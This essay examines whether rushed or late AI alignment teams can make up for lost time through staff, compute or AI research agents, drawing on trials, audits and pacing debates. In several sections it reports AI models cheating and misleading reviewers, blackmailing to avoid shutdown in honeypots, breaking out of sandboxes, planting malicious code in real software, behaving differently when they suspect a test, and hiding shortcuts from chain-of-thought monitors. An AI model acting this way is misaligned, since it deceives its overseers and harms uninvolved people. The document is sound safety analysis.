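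In August 2026, while its largest planned training run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the delay, with its new safety and security requirements in place. An alignment team needs to influence decisions like this.

Anthropic's delay in November is a better example, because the company had no incident to respond to. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company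 also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects focused on alignment and related work. It is unclear how much the alignment team had to do with the decision. Amodei presents it as the company holding itself to a higher standard, and it would be useful to know whether a particular piece of evidence changed anyone's mind.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that the company moves too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, The News International, 2026). Over his three and a half years there, he produced a report every three or four months on average. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson also criticised the company's habit of releasing a system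 and improving the safeguards when problems emerge, and said that the time for trial and error was over (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, Reuters report in The Express Tribune, 2026). His is one departing employee's account, but he was well placed to see how much time went into the evidence. If he is right, even a large and wealthy developer can rush its safety staff by releasing models too often.

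### Methods that other companies can use

A strong team can help other developers by sharing what it learns, and Bowman hopes this would also keep governments informed of the risk. Turning a fix for one model into a method that works for others takes time and doesn't bring the team's own release any closer, so a rushed team will mostly use other teams' lessons rather than share its own.

Shlegeris argues in *Ten people on the inside* that the value of such work depends on which company is ahead. If a careless company has a clear lead, a more responsible company behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader could adopt over reducing the risk from its own AI. If several careless companies are level, the concerned staff at each should focus on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave public research to people elsewhere.

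### Ten concerned people in a careless company

In Shlegeris's ten-person scenario, the ten people lack most of a strong team's advantages. He suspects that their company would be least concerned about scheming, in which an AI system hides misaligned aims so that it can act on them later. He finds it "scarily plausible" that a situation like this will arise, either because the leading company is careless or because several companies have powerful AI at the same time and some of them are careless.

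The ten can attempt the same things as any other alignment team, but they can't make anyone cooperate. They can gather evidence of danger, which might win them more support, and add safeguards that make it harder for an AI system to escape or cause other serious trouble. They can also do research aimed at a model that people could trust with further work.

The ten can use only cheap measures because their budget is small. They also have to keep their colleagues happy, because Shlegeris imagines a company that, like many start-ups, lets people do what they think is useful without asking for much permission. Suppose the ten require every engineer to get approval before an AI agent can use a new system. The engineers complain, and a manager with a deadline drops the rule. If the ten instead read the agents' records themselves and bother an engineer only when they find something alarming, few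 people have reason to object. Shlegeris thinks many, though not all, of the methods for limiting the damage from a misaligned model can work this way.

He gives no figure for how much the ten could reduce the risk, but he says that "ten is much better than zero". If nobody else at the company is looking for misalignment, even a basic monitor may catch something that would otherwise go unnoticed. The ten could also get help from outside the company, where he expects far more people to share their concerns.

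His advice to people thinking of leaving AI companies fits this view. He usually tells them to stay if the company has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. Anthropic is an exception, because so many people there would try to introduce reasonable safeguards that one more makes much less difference. If he is right, each of the first few careful people at a company reduces the risk more than each person who joins later. A strong team could then be many times larger than a rushed one without reducing the risk proportionally more.

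Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety paper, was the sceptic who thought that almost no useful measure leaves colleagues' work untouched. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, he argued that Shlegeris was badly underestimating how complicated a large company's systems are and how many constraints its staff work under. Shah thinks even pestering colleagues for information makes their work harder. Another commenter agreed and said colleagues would resist because, in a hurried company, things only just work, people have already moved on to the next task, and any change might break something. The commenter thought that anyone who wants a change should therefore offer colleagues a benefit in return.

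Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. He also pointed out that the ten would mainly deal with AI systems used inside the company, so they would seldom have to touch customer products. Shah granted that he might be generalising too much from Google. He had made an exception for checking records after the fact, partly because it could be combined with analysis the company wanted anyway. Another commenter suggested looking for safety measures that also improve the product, such as catching jailbreaks.

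With these concessions, the ten could do some useful work, but not everything a strong team does. They could read records and find suspicious behaviour. They could not hold back a release, and they could not easily change how the company trains its models, because the people in charge of training would have to cooperate. If they found a serious fault through monitoring, they would need someone else to act on it.

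Other objections concern what the company might do to the ten. It might keep information within separate departments, so that the ten couldn't see the riskiest projects. Shah replied that poor communication needs no deliberate policy, because it happens by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless the company works to prevent it. The company might also decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. If AI does most of the work, a small trusted group might develop the most powerful systems in secret, and the ten might not know that the project existed.

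The company might also block the research the ten hope to use as evidence, or refuse to let them publish it. The commenter who raised this problem said managers might be equally sceptical of evidence from outside, and didn't know how to reconcile the two points. Someone else proposed whistleblowing and anonymous leaks. Those might work once the ten had something concrete to reveal, but could easily lead the company to stop tolerating the ten.

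### How much compute would the ten get?

The guesses about how much compute the ten would get range from 0.3% to 3%, and all start from their 1% share of the company's researchers. The commenter who persuaded Shlegeris to go as high as 3% thought the ten could get more than their share because some of their projects would be obviously reasonable for several purposes. These might include monitoring how staff use the company's AI or fine-tuning a model to give forecasts and advice.

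Shah started from the same point and adjusted down to 0.3%. He argued that alignment researchers need less compute than people who train frontier models, and that the company would value their experiments less than those of its other researchers. He thought a well-selected group might get 1%, but saw no reason to assume that the ten would be well selected.

Another commenter found 3% hard to believe and thought it was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team. That team's history supports the sceptics. If a group co-led by the company's chief scientist couldn't get the compute it was promised, ten people whom management merely tolerates would be unlikely to do better.

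The dispute may matter less than the tenfold range suggests. Shah didn't think it mattered much, because the ten could do useful safety work with 0.3%, and the industry's growth has since strengthened that point. Anthropic has recently been spending close to $40 billion a year on compute. At that rate, 3% would be about $1.2 billion a year and 0.3% about $120 million, which is $12 million for each of the ten. The smaller sum would pay for many experiments, though it might not cover monitoring all of the company's AI agents or retraining its largest model.

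Shlegeris has since become less attached to the idea. In Redwood Research's essay on trade-offs, he still thinks it reasonably likely that a few people using techniques that need few resources will be an important source of risk reduction, but he is now more interested in getting companies to make larger sacrifices for safety. He worries that thinking from the company's point of view biased him towards finding the best uses of weak influence rather than ways to change how developers handle dangerous AI. A reader of the essay worried that as models get better at hacking, they will be more able to attack the monitors, which could wipe out many of the gains from the measures the ten depend on.

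## Can more staff or AI labour make up for missing years?

A team that starts late but has plenty of money could hire quickly or run thousands of copies of an AI model as researchers. How much this would help depends on how much alignment research workers can do in parallel rather than in sequence.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew this distinction with a toy example in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose that aligning a powerful AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish, but if it is 24 years away, the alignment work can't be finished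 in time, even if researchers have completed all 900 of the divisible person-years.

Soares thinks work that advances both alignment and capability does more harm than good if it completes divisible research that others could have done later but uses up calendar time that nobody can replace. He was arguing against colleagues who defend such work on the grounds that it helps alignment more than capability.

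His clearest example of research that can be split among many people is studying an AI system's mind much as a psychologist might, because many people could make observations at once. Research that needs a theory of how minds or optimisation work has to be done in sequence, because the later steps depend on having the right concepts. In the worst case, he thinks, a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory and are young enough to replace it.

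One reader objected that Soares's examples of sequential work were all theoretical, and that engineering is much easier to divide, citing the pace of wartime invention. Another replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to do it, even in principle. A third thought the argument holds if success requires a complete theory, but not if a practical craft is enough for AI systems at about human level and those systems can then help align the next ones. Much of what alignment teams do today, such as auditing models and building monitors, is closer to this kind of craft than to theory. If that craft is enough, a late start is less damaging than Soares's example suggests.

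Extra researchers may not speed up existing projects at all. Soares has also complained that talented newcomers to alignment tend to pursue their own research directions. That still improves the odds that somebody is right. If each direction had a 10% chance of working, ten independent ones would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But if each direction took 30 years to explore, any success would still take 30 years.

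### What a larger workforce can save

A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law gives the gain from adding workers:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Here f is the share of the work that people must do in sequence, and s is how many times faster the larger workforce gets through the rest. If a project would otherwise take ten years and f = 0.3, three of those years are sequential and seven are divisible. With s = 10, the seven years shrink to 0.7 and the project takes 3.7 years. Even an unlimited workforce could not finish it in less than three years.

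| Share that is sequential (f) | Years if s = 10 | Years if s = 100 | Minimum years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured f for alignment research. A team with two years left would finish in time if f were 0.1, but no number of helpers would let it finish in time if f were 0.3. Increasing the speed from ten times to a hundred times saves less than a year in every row.

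A company can't get a high s just by spending money, either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that how much research effort a field can use depends on its methods and tools for dividing, coordinating and combining the work. For example, better software for getting many AI agents to cooperate on one project would raise s.

AI researchers might also get through the sequential steps faster than people do, which the formula doesn't account for. If they worked three times faster, the three sequential years in the first example would become one, and the whole project would take 1.7 years. Some steps wouldn't speed up this much, because the length of a training run depends on the hardware, and a person may have to understand one result before approving the next experiment.

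### Trials of AI systems as alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can do alignment research without much human help. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents' work was scored on a scale where 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as it possibly could.

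Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work. They cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which the agents had not worked on. The second-best method worked for mathematics but made programming results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. An alignment team would care about this result most, but it is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail at scale, because Anthropic tested only one idea with a simple scoring method.

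Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to be judging and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

A second, broader trial, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. Teams of five agents spent up to 48 hours on each fault, proposing ways to retrain the model, testing them and comparing scores. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents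 found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for the experiments, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

The comparison favoured the agents because the people submitted an idea and had no chance to improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in some it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what its method did.

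In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is a small gap for so little work, but Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit, which covered only the ten chosen faults.

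It is less clear whether the agents still need people to choose what to work on. Chen and colleagues found that giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents building new benchmarks, found that people still played a pivotal role in coming up with ideas. These results are compatible because Chen's agents already had benchmarks that people had chosen, whereas much of the work of building a benchmark is deciding what it should measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents are not good enough at locating where cheating occurred in a piece of research.

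In Chen's main trial, each experiment trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a computer scored the result. Alignment research could hardly be easier to divide. The trials are good evidence that AI labour can make s very large, but they provide little evidence about f. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to show up only when models work for days at a time, which would make each experiment take much longer. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

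### An army of AI researchers

Anthropic's technical write-up of the first trial suggests that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours, which would appeal to a late team. Even the ten people in Shlegeris's careless company might have about $120 million of compute a year, on the lowest guess of their share. At $22 per agent-hour, that would buy more than five million hours of work, about as many as 2,700 people work in a year.

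However, somebody has to judge what the agents produce. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which people gradually delegate more of the research to AI agents, and each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. They argue that even if the first generation is not scheming, a company could still release a dangerously misaligned model because everyone believes an incorrect safety assessment.

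Experts can check the results of some research tasks, such as a mathematical proof, but a team can't safely test whether a powerful model would do something catastrophic if it had the chance. The team has to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much they reveal. Bowkis and colleagues think that people's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. If people train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

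Evidence from many studies is also difficult to combine, because the studies may share errors. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a misaligned model. All five will be wrong about once in 3,000 times if their errors are independent, but one time in five if a shared assumption makes them always err together. Copies of one AI model share their weights and training, so a thousand studies by such copies may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent studies.

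Science usually corrects errors of this kind through later experiments. Physicists took decades to give up the idea that light travels through an invisible ether. An alignment team that wrongly clears a powerful model may not have that long to correct its mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI agents need to do hard-to-check work reliably the first time, and they see no established way to train agents to do this.

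Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, and warns that human review will limit progress if people can't keep up. A large AI workforce therefore makes experienced alignment researchers more useful, because they are the most likely to spot a bad result. A rushed team could buy as many AI agents as a strong team and still be able to trust much less of their work.

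The agents may also be misaligned, and scheming agents could sabotage the research meant to align their successors. Chen's agents mostly cheated for better scores and, in the researchers' view, were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent might report its results selectively or tamper with the scoring. A team could use a different model as a monitor, but would then need a reason to trust the monitor. A team that starts late depends more on its AI workers and has had less time to find out whether they are trustworthy.

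Finally, AI labour also speeds up capability research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 staff from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Suppose that dangerous AI would arrive in four years without AI labour, and that AI labour makes capability research four times as fast but alignment research only twice as fast. Dangerous AI would then arrive in one year, and the alignment team would have done two years' worth of work by then instead of four.

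Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect such a gap. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, so they get quick and reliable feedback. A company could narrow the gap by assigning a larger share of its AI labour to safety. An alignment team that started late needs that larger share, because giving every team more AI labour could leave it further behind.

### Spending a lead just before handoff

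If AI labour becomes more useful as models improve, a company that can pause only briefly has to decide when to do so. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap is a rough draft of a plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. It recommends pausing shortly before handoff, when humans let AI systems run further AI development, including its safety work. The company would keep improving its models until they could do all the research needed for a handoff. It would then stop making them more generally capable and spend most of its lead checking that they were trustworthy and good at safety work.

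The main reason to wait before pausing is that a month of pause produces more research when the AIs doing it are better. The company can also study the models it is about to trust, instead of weaker ones. The plan assumes that safeguards can keep the risk from misaligned models fairly low until the pause. Building much more capable AI before pausing would probably gain little, because the AI systems would have to wait for people to understand and check their work. The company should save some of its lead, since the AI systems will need time to work carefully after the handoff. Even so, the roadmap describes AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome of the plan.

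Sequential work weakens the case for delaying a pause until AI labour is more productive. Suppose a company can pause for six months, and AI labour makes divisible safety research twice as fast now but ten times as fast just before handoff. If all the work were divisible, pausing now would yield 12 months of research and pausing later would yield 60. If 30% of the work is sequential (f = 0.3), the figures are about 9 and 16. Waiting still yields more research, but the advantage is much smaller, and the company has to accept the risk of running more dangerous models in the meantime.

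The roadmap allows for exceptions. A company should pause earlier if its safeguards stop working sooner than expected, or if its lead is long enough for more than one pause. Weak security can also favour an early slowdown. If rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's methods, they slow down when it does, so the leader loses little of its advantage. A safety team with no influence over its company may have to do its basic research on more capable models than it would choose.

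Companies may never deliberately hand the work over to AI systems. The roadmap predicts that they will improve their models too quickly and keep people nominally in charge until those people can no longer follow what is going on. The AI systems would then take over the work gradually, and the alignment team would never get the pause it had planned for.

### How much time does a six-week delay buy?

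Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks shows how hard it is to gain time by delaying training. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

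Delaying the start of one training run by six weeks delays the arrival of dangerous AI by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The staff can still look for better training methods, and they can use existing models to help. When the run begins in January, they can apply whatever they have learned since November.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains this effect for a different proposal, a shared limit on how good pretrained models may become. If research on algorithms continues under the limit, companies accumulate unused improvements and can catch up very quickly once the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that further fine-tuning of today's pretrained models could produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, delaying the next pretraining run wouldn't hold up the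 most worrying development.

The six weeks help Anthropic's alignment team more than two or three extra days would, because some of its work has to be ready before that particular run begins. The team might need to check the training data or plan tests for the new model, and the technical staff whom Anthropic moved from capability work can help. A hundred people working for six weeks would add nearly 12 person-years of labour. But a long project that has to be done step by step and finished before dangerous AI arrives gains only the two or three days.

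A much shorter delay can have more effect if a company repeats it, because each generation of models then contributes later to the next. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland estimates that if this continued as AI research became automated, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

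*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for companies in general. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates with the AI Futures Project's model that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The delay is limited because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

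Amodei suggested in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI systems helping with the research, and so would probably require an agreement with China. One extra year would be about three times the extra time Gould and Bostock expect from the 60-day wait.

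## What do tests of AI models show about alignment effort?

Extra time and staff lower the risk only if they make models behave better or make badly behaved models easier to catch. Researchers can measure both with today's models. But most of the evidence compares training methods or successive models, so we have to infer how much the team mattered.

### Hunting for a planted fault

An auditing game is close to an experiment on the alignment team itself. One group trains a model with a secret fault, and other groups try to find it. If the organisers gave some groups more time, more people or fuller access to the model than others, comparing the groups' success would show how much those resources help.

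Such an experiment needs many groups. Suppose two groups get ample resources and two get very little, and only the two well-equipped groups find the fault. If resources made no difference and two of the four groups were going to succeed anyway, this result would still happen by chance one time in six. With five groups on each side, the same clean split would happen by chance only once in 252 times. Differences in skill can also distort the comparison, because one exceptional auditor can decide the result for a whole group.

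In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it can. Such results help a team choose its tools, but they are less informative about how an overworked team would do with them. Auditors in a game may also have an advantage over a real team if they know there is something to find. A team checking a model before release has to decide when to stop looking, since the model may be sound.

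### A quick fix and a better one

The most detailed evidence on what alignment work can achieve comes from Anthropic's attempt to fix one fault. In 2025 the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and compared several fixes.

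They measured the fault with three honeypots, which are scenarios built to tempt a model into blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the model used in most of the experiments, misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Its pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so it could not have read about them.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptation. They then varied the answers, the amount of data and finally the kind of situation.

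| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of data (word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

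The last two rows have the same score, but the training was very different. In the 85-million-token set, an AI agent faces a temptation much like the one in the test. In the smaller set, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. Nothing in these conversations resembles an AI agent deciding whether to blackmail an engineer.

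The researchers told the two remedies apart with a broader automated audit that neither set of data imitated. The model trained to give advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misalignment on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

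A similar difference appeared in models that Anthropic released. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the imitation honeypots, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the two released models also differ in other ways.

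A rushed team that tried the imitation honeypots would have seen misbehaviour fall from 22% to about 1%, and with a launch approaching it would have had little reason to continue. It would have learned that the problem remained only by running a second test that it had not trained against. Anthropic is far from a rushed team, yet it used the imitation honeypots in two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Its researchers needed time as well as money to find a better method.

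They spent much of that time working out the cause. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools. They came to think that when it acted as an agent, it therefore relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They also considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, but thought this less likely.

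This explanation suggested remedies that researchers would not have found by training against the test. One was to train a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on fiction about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Another remedy was to list some tools in the ordinary safety chats, even though the model never needed them. Its scores on the honeypots then improved faster. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning that might have undone it.

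The better remedy didn't require more computing power, as the advice conversations were one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of imitation honeypots. But it did require careful preparation, with Claude writing each answer and then rewriting it to fit the constitution as closely as possible. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour in the honeypots rose from about 1% to 19%. A team that skipped this step would have got almost no benefit and might well have concluded that the idea was wrong.

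Anthropic has published the method, so a rushed team elsewhere can try it without repeating the search. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the method may depend on details of Anthropic's training that they haven't documented. They also don't claim that it would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. The study compared remedies used by one team, so although it shows that a better remedy existed and took many experiments to find, it doesn't show how often a rushed team would have found it.

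In December 2026, seven months after this study, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The study's results already contained signs of this problem. After training on the constitution documents, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this was still true of Opus 4.5. Some training does carry over to new situations, but a team has to check each time whether it has.

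### How much credit for the fall in sandbox-breaking?

Changes between one model and the next are harder to interpret than controlled experiments. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a model can reach, and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

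The whole improvement came between the first two models. Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish the difference between 3.3% and 3.1% from chance, so this test can't show that the alignment team's work between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 helped.

Some of the larger fall may be due to the comparison starting with an unusually aggressive model. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. After one unusually bad model, a company's next model will probably look better even without any special effort.

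Better skills could also have contributed to the fall. A model that can finish its task inside the sandbox has less need to use a password from outside, although greater skill also makes it easier to get out. If Anthropic trained its newer models on cases like these, the fall might be another quick fix that improves the score on this test but changes little elsewhere.

The measures also did not all improve together. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which came between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An outside tester also saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it should not have been able to access. Anthropic rated this a minor incident.

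Alignment work probably caused some of the drop from 39% to 3.3%. To find out how much, Anthropic would have to fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model, one with the new alignment training and one without it, and test both in the sandbox. Kutasov and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on the honeypots, so their smaller improvements are better evidence than this larger one.

### Models that suspect a test

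Another weakness of the sandbox scores is that a model may recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test. In one case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

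Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it, using tools that read the model's internal activity. An investigator examines each transcript from the company's automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

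The essay complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. That matters a great deal for the 3.1%. Suppose, as a worst case, that Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox when awareness affects its choices, so that all its misbehaviour comes from the remaining scenarios:

rate when unaware = measured rate / (1 − share of scenarios affected by awareness)

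If awareness affected 43% of the scenarios, the rate in the others would be 5.4%, still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. If it affected 96%, the rate would be about 78%, and the newer model would be worse than Mythos 5. The 96% figure is almost certainly much too high, because a passing thought about being tested need not change the model's behavior. Both shares also come from other tests, and Mythos 5 may also have suspected it was being tested. But the calculation shows that a rate of 3.1% is consistent with either real progress or none.

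An outsider measured the effect directly in a couple of days. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line to the start of the prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result is relevant to Mythos 5.2 because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

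With the line announcing a test, the newer model cheats 46 percentage points less than the older one. Without it, the gap is 23 points, so half of the apparent improvement in this one task disappears. The other half may be the result of better training, although Fable 5.2 might also have detected the test without being told. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it would be unwise to assume the same fraction holds for other tests.

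The same author had at first been impressed by Fable 5.2, which seemed almost never to cheat in most parts of a larger benchmark. The grader had marked some runs as cheating, but this looked like a mistake because the model's account of its work was so convincing. Closer inspection showed that the model had lied by claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. A hurried reviewer would probably have believed the model and corrected the grader.

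Models don't always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that reasoning about being evaluated made a model take fewer covert actions. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. Its behaviour depended on what it thought the scenario was for. It acted unethically more often when it took the situation for a puzzle or a hacking contest, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was clearly the intended solution.

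A test can therefore make a model look worse than it would be in real use, but AISI has a good reason not to dismiss bad results on those grounds. In July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

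A model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour under the same belief deserves less trust, because the model may stop behaving well once it no longer thinks it is being tested.

Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Both organisations had skilled staff and had studied the incident closely. If they can't agree on how much of the improvement is real, a small team with a week before launch has little chance of working this out for its own model.

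### A mistake that looked like progress

Some apparent improvements are actually setbacks. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model had learned that writing about a shortcut lowered its score. A team that counted shortcuts by reading the chain of thought would have seen a large improvement and might have adopted the penalty on purpose. Google could discover this only because it had a way to detect shortcuts that the model didn't mention. The company cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

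Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar mistakes, but Google's figures show how such a mistake can affect a safety score. The error damages both the training and the measurement. An ordinary monitor would detect a training fault that only made the model cheat more, but this error also makes the monitor less reliable while improving its readings. A team that relies on the monitor therefore becomes more confident when it has less reason to be.

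Having a second, independent way of counting shortcuts is probably one of the larger advantages of a strong team, though nobody has measured this advantage. A second count seems wasteful as long as the first one works, so a team with a small budget and impatient managers would find it hard to justify the expense.

### From test scores to the chance of catastrophe

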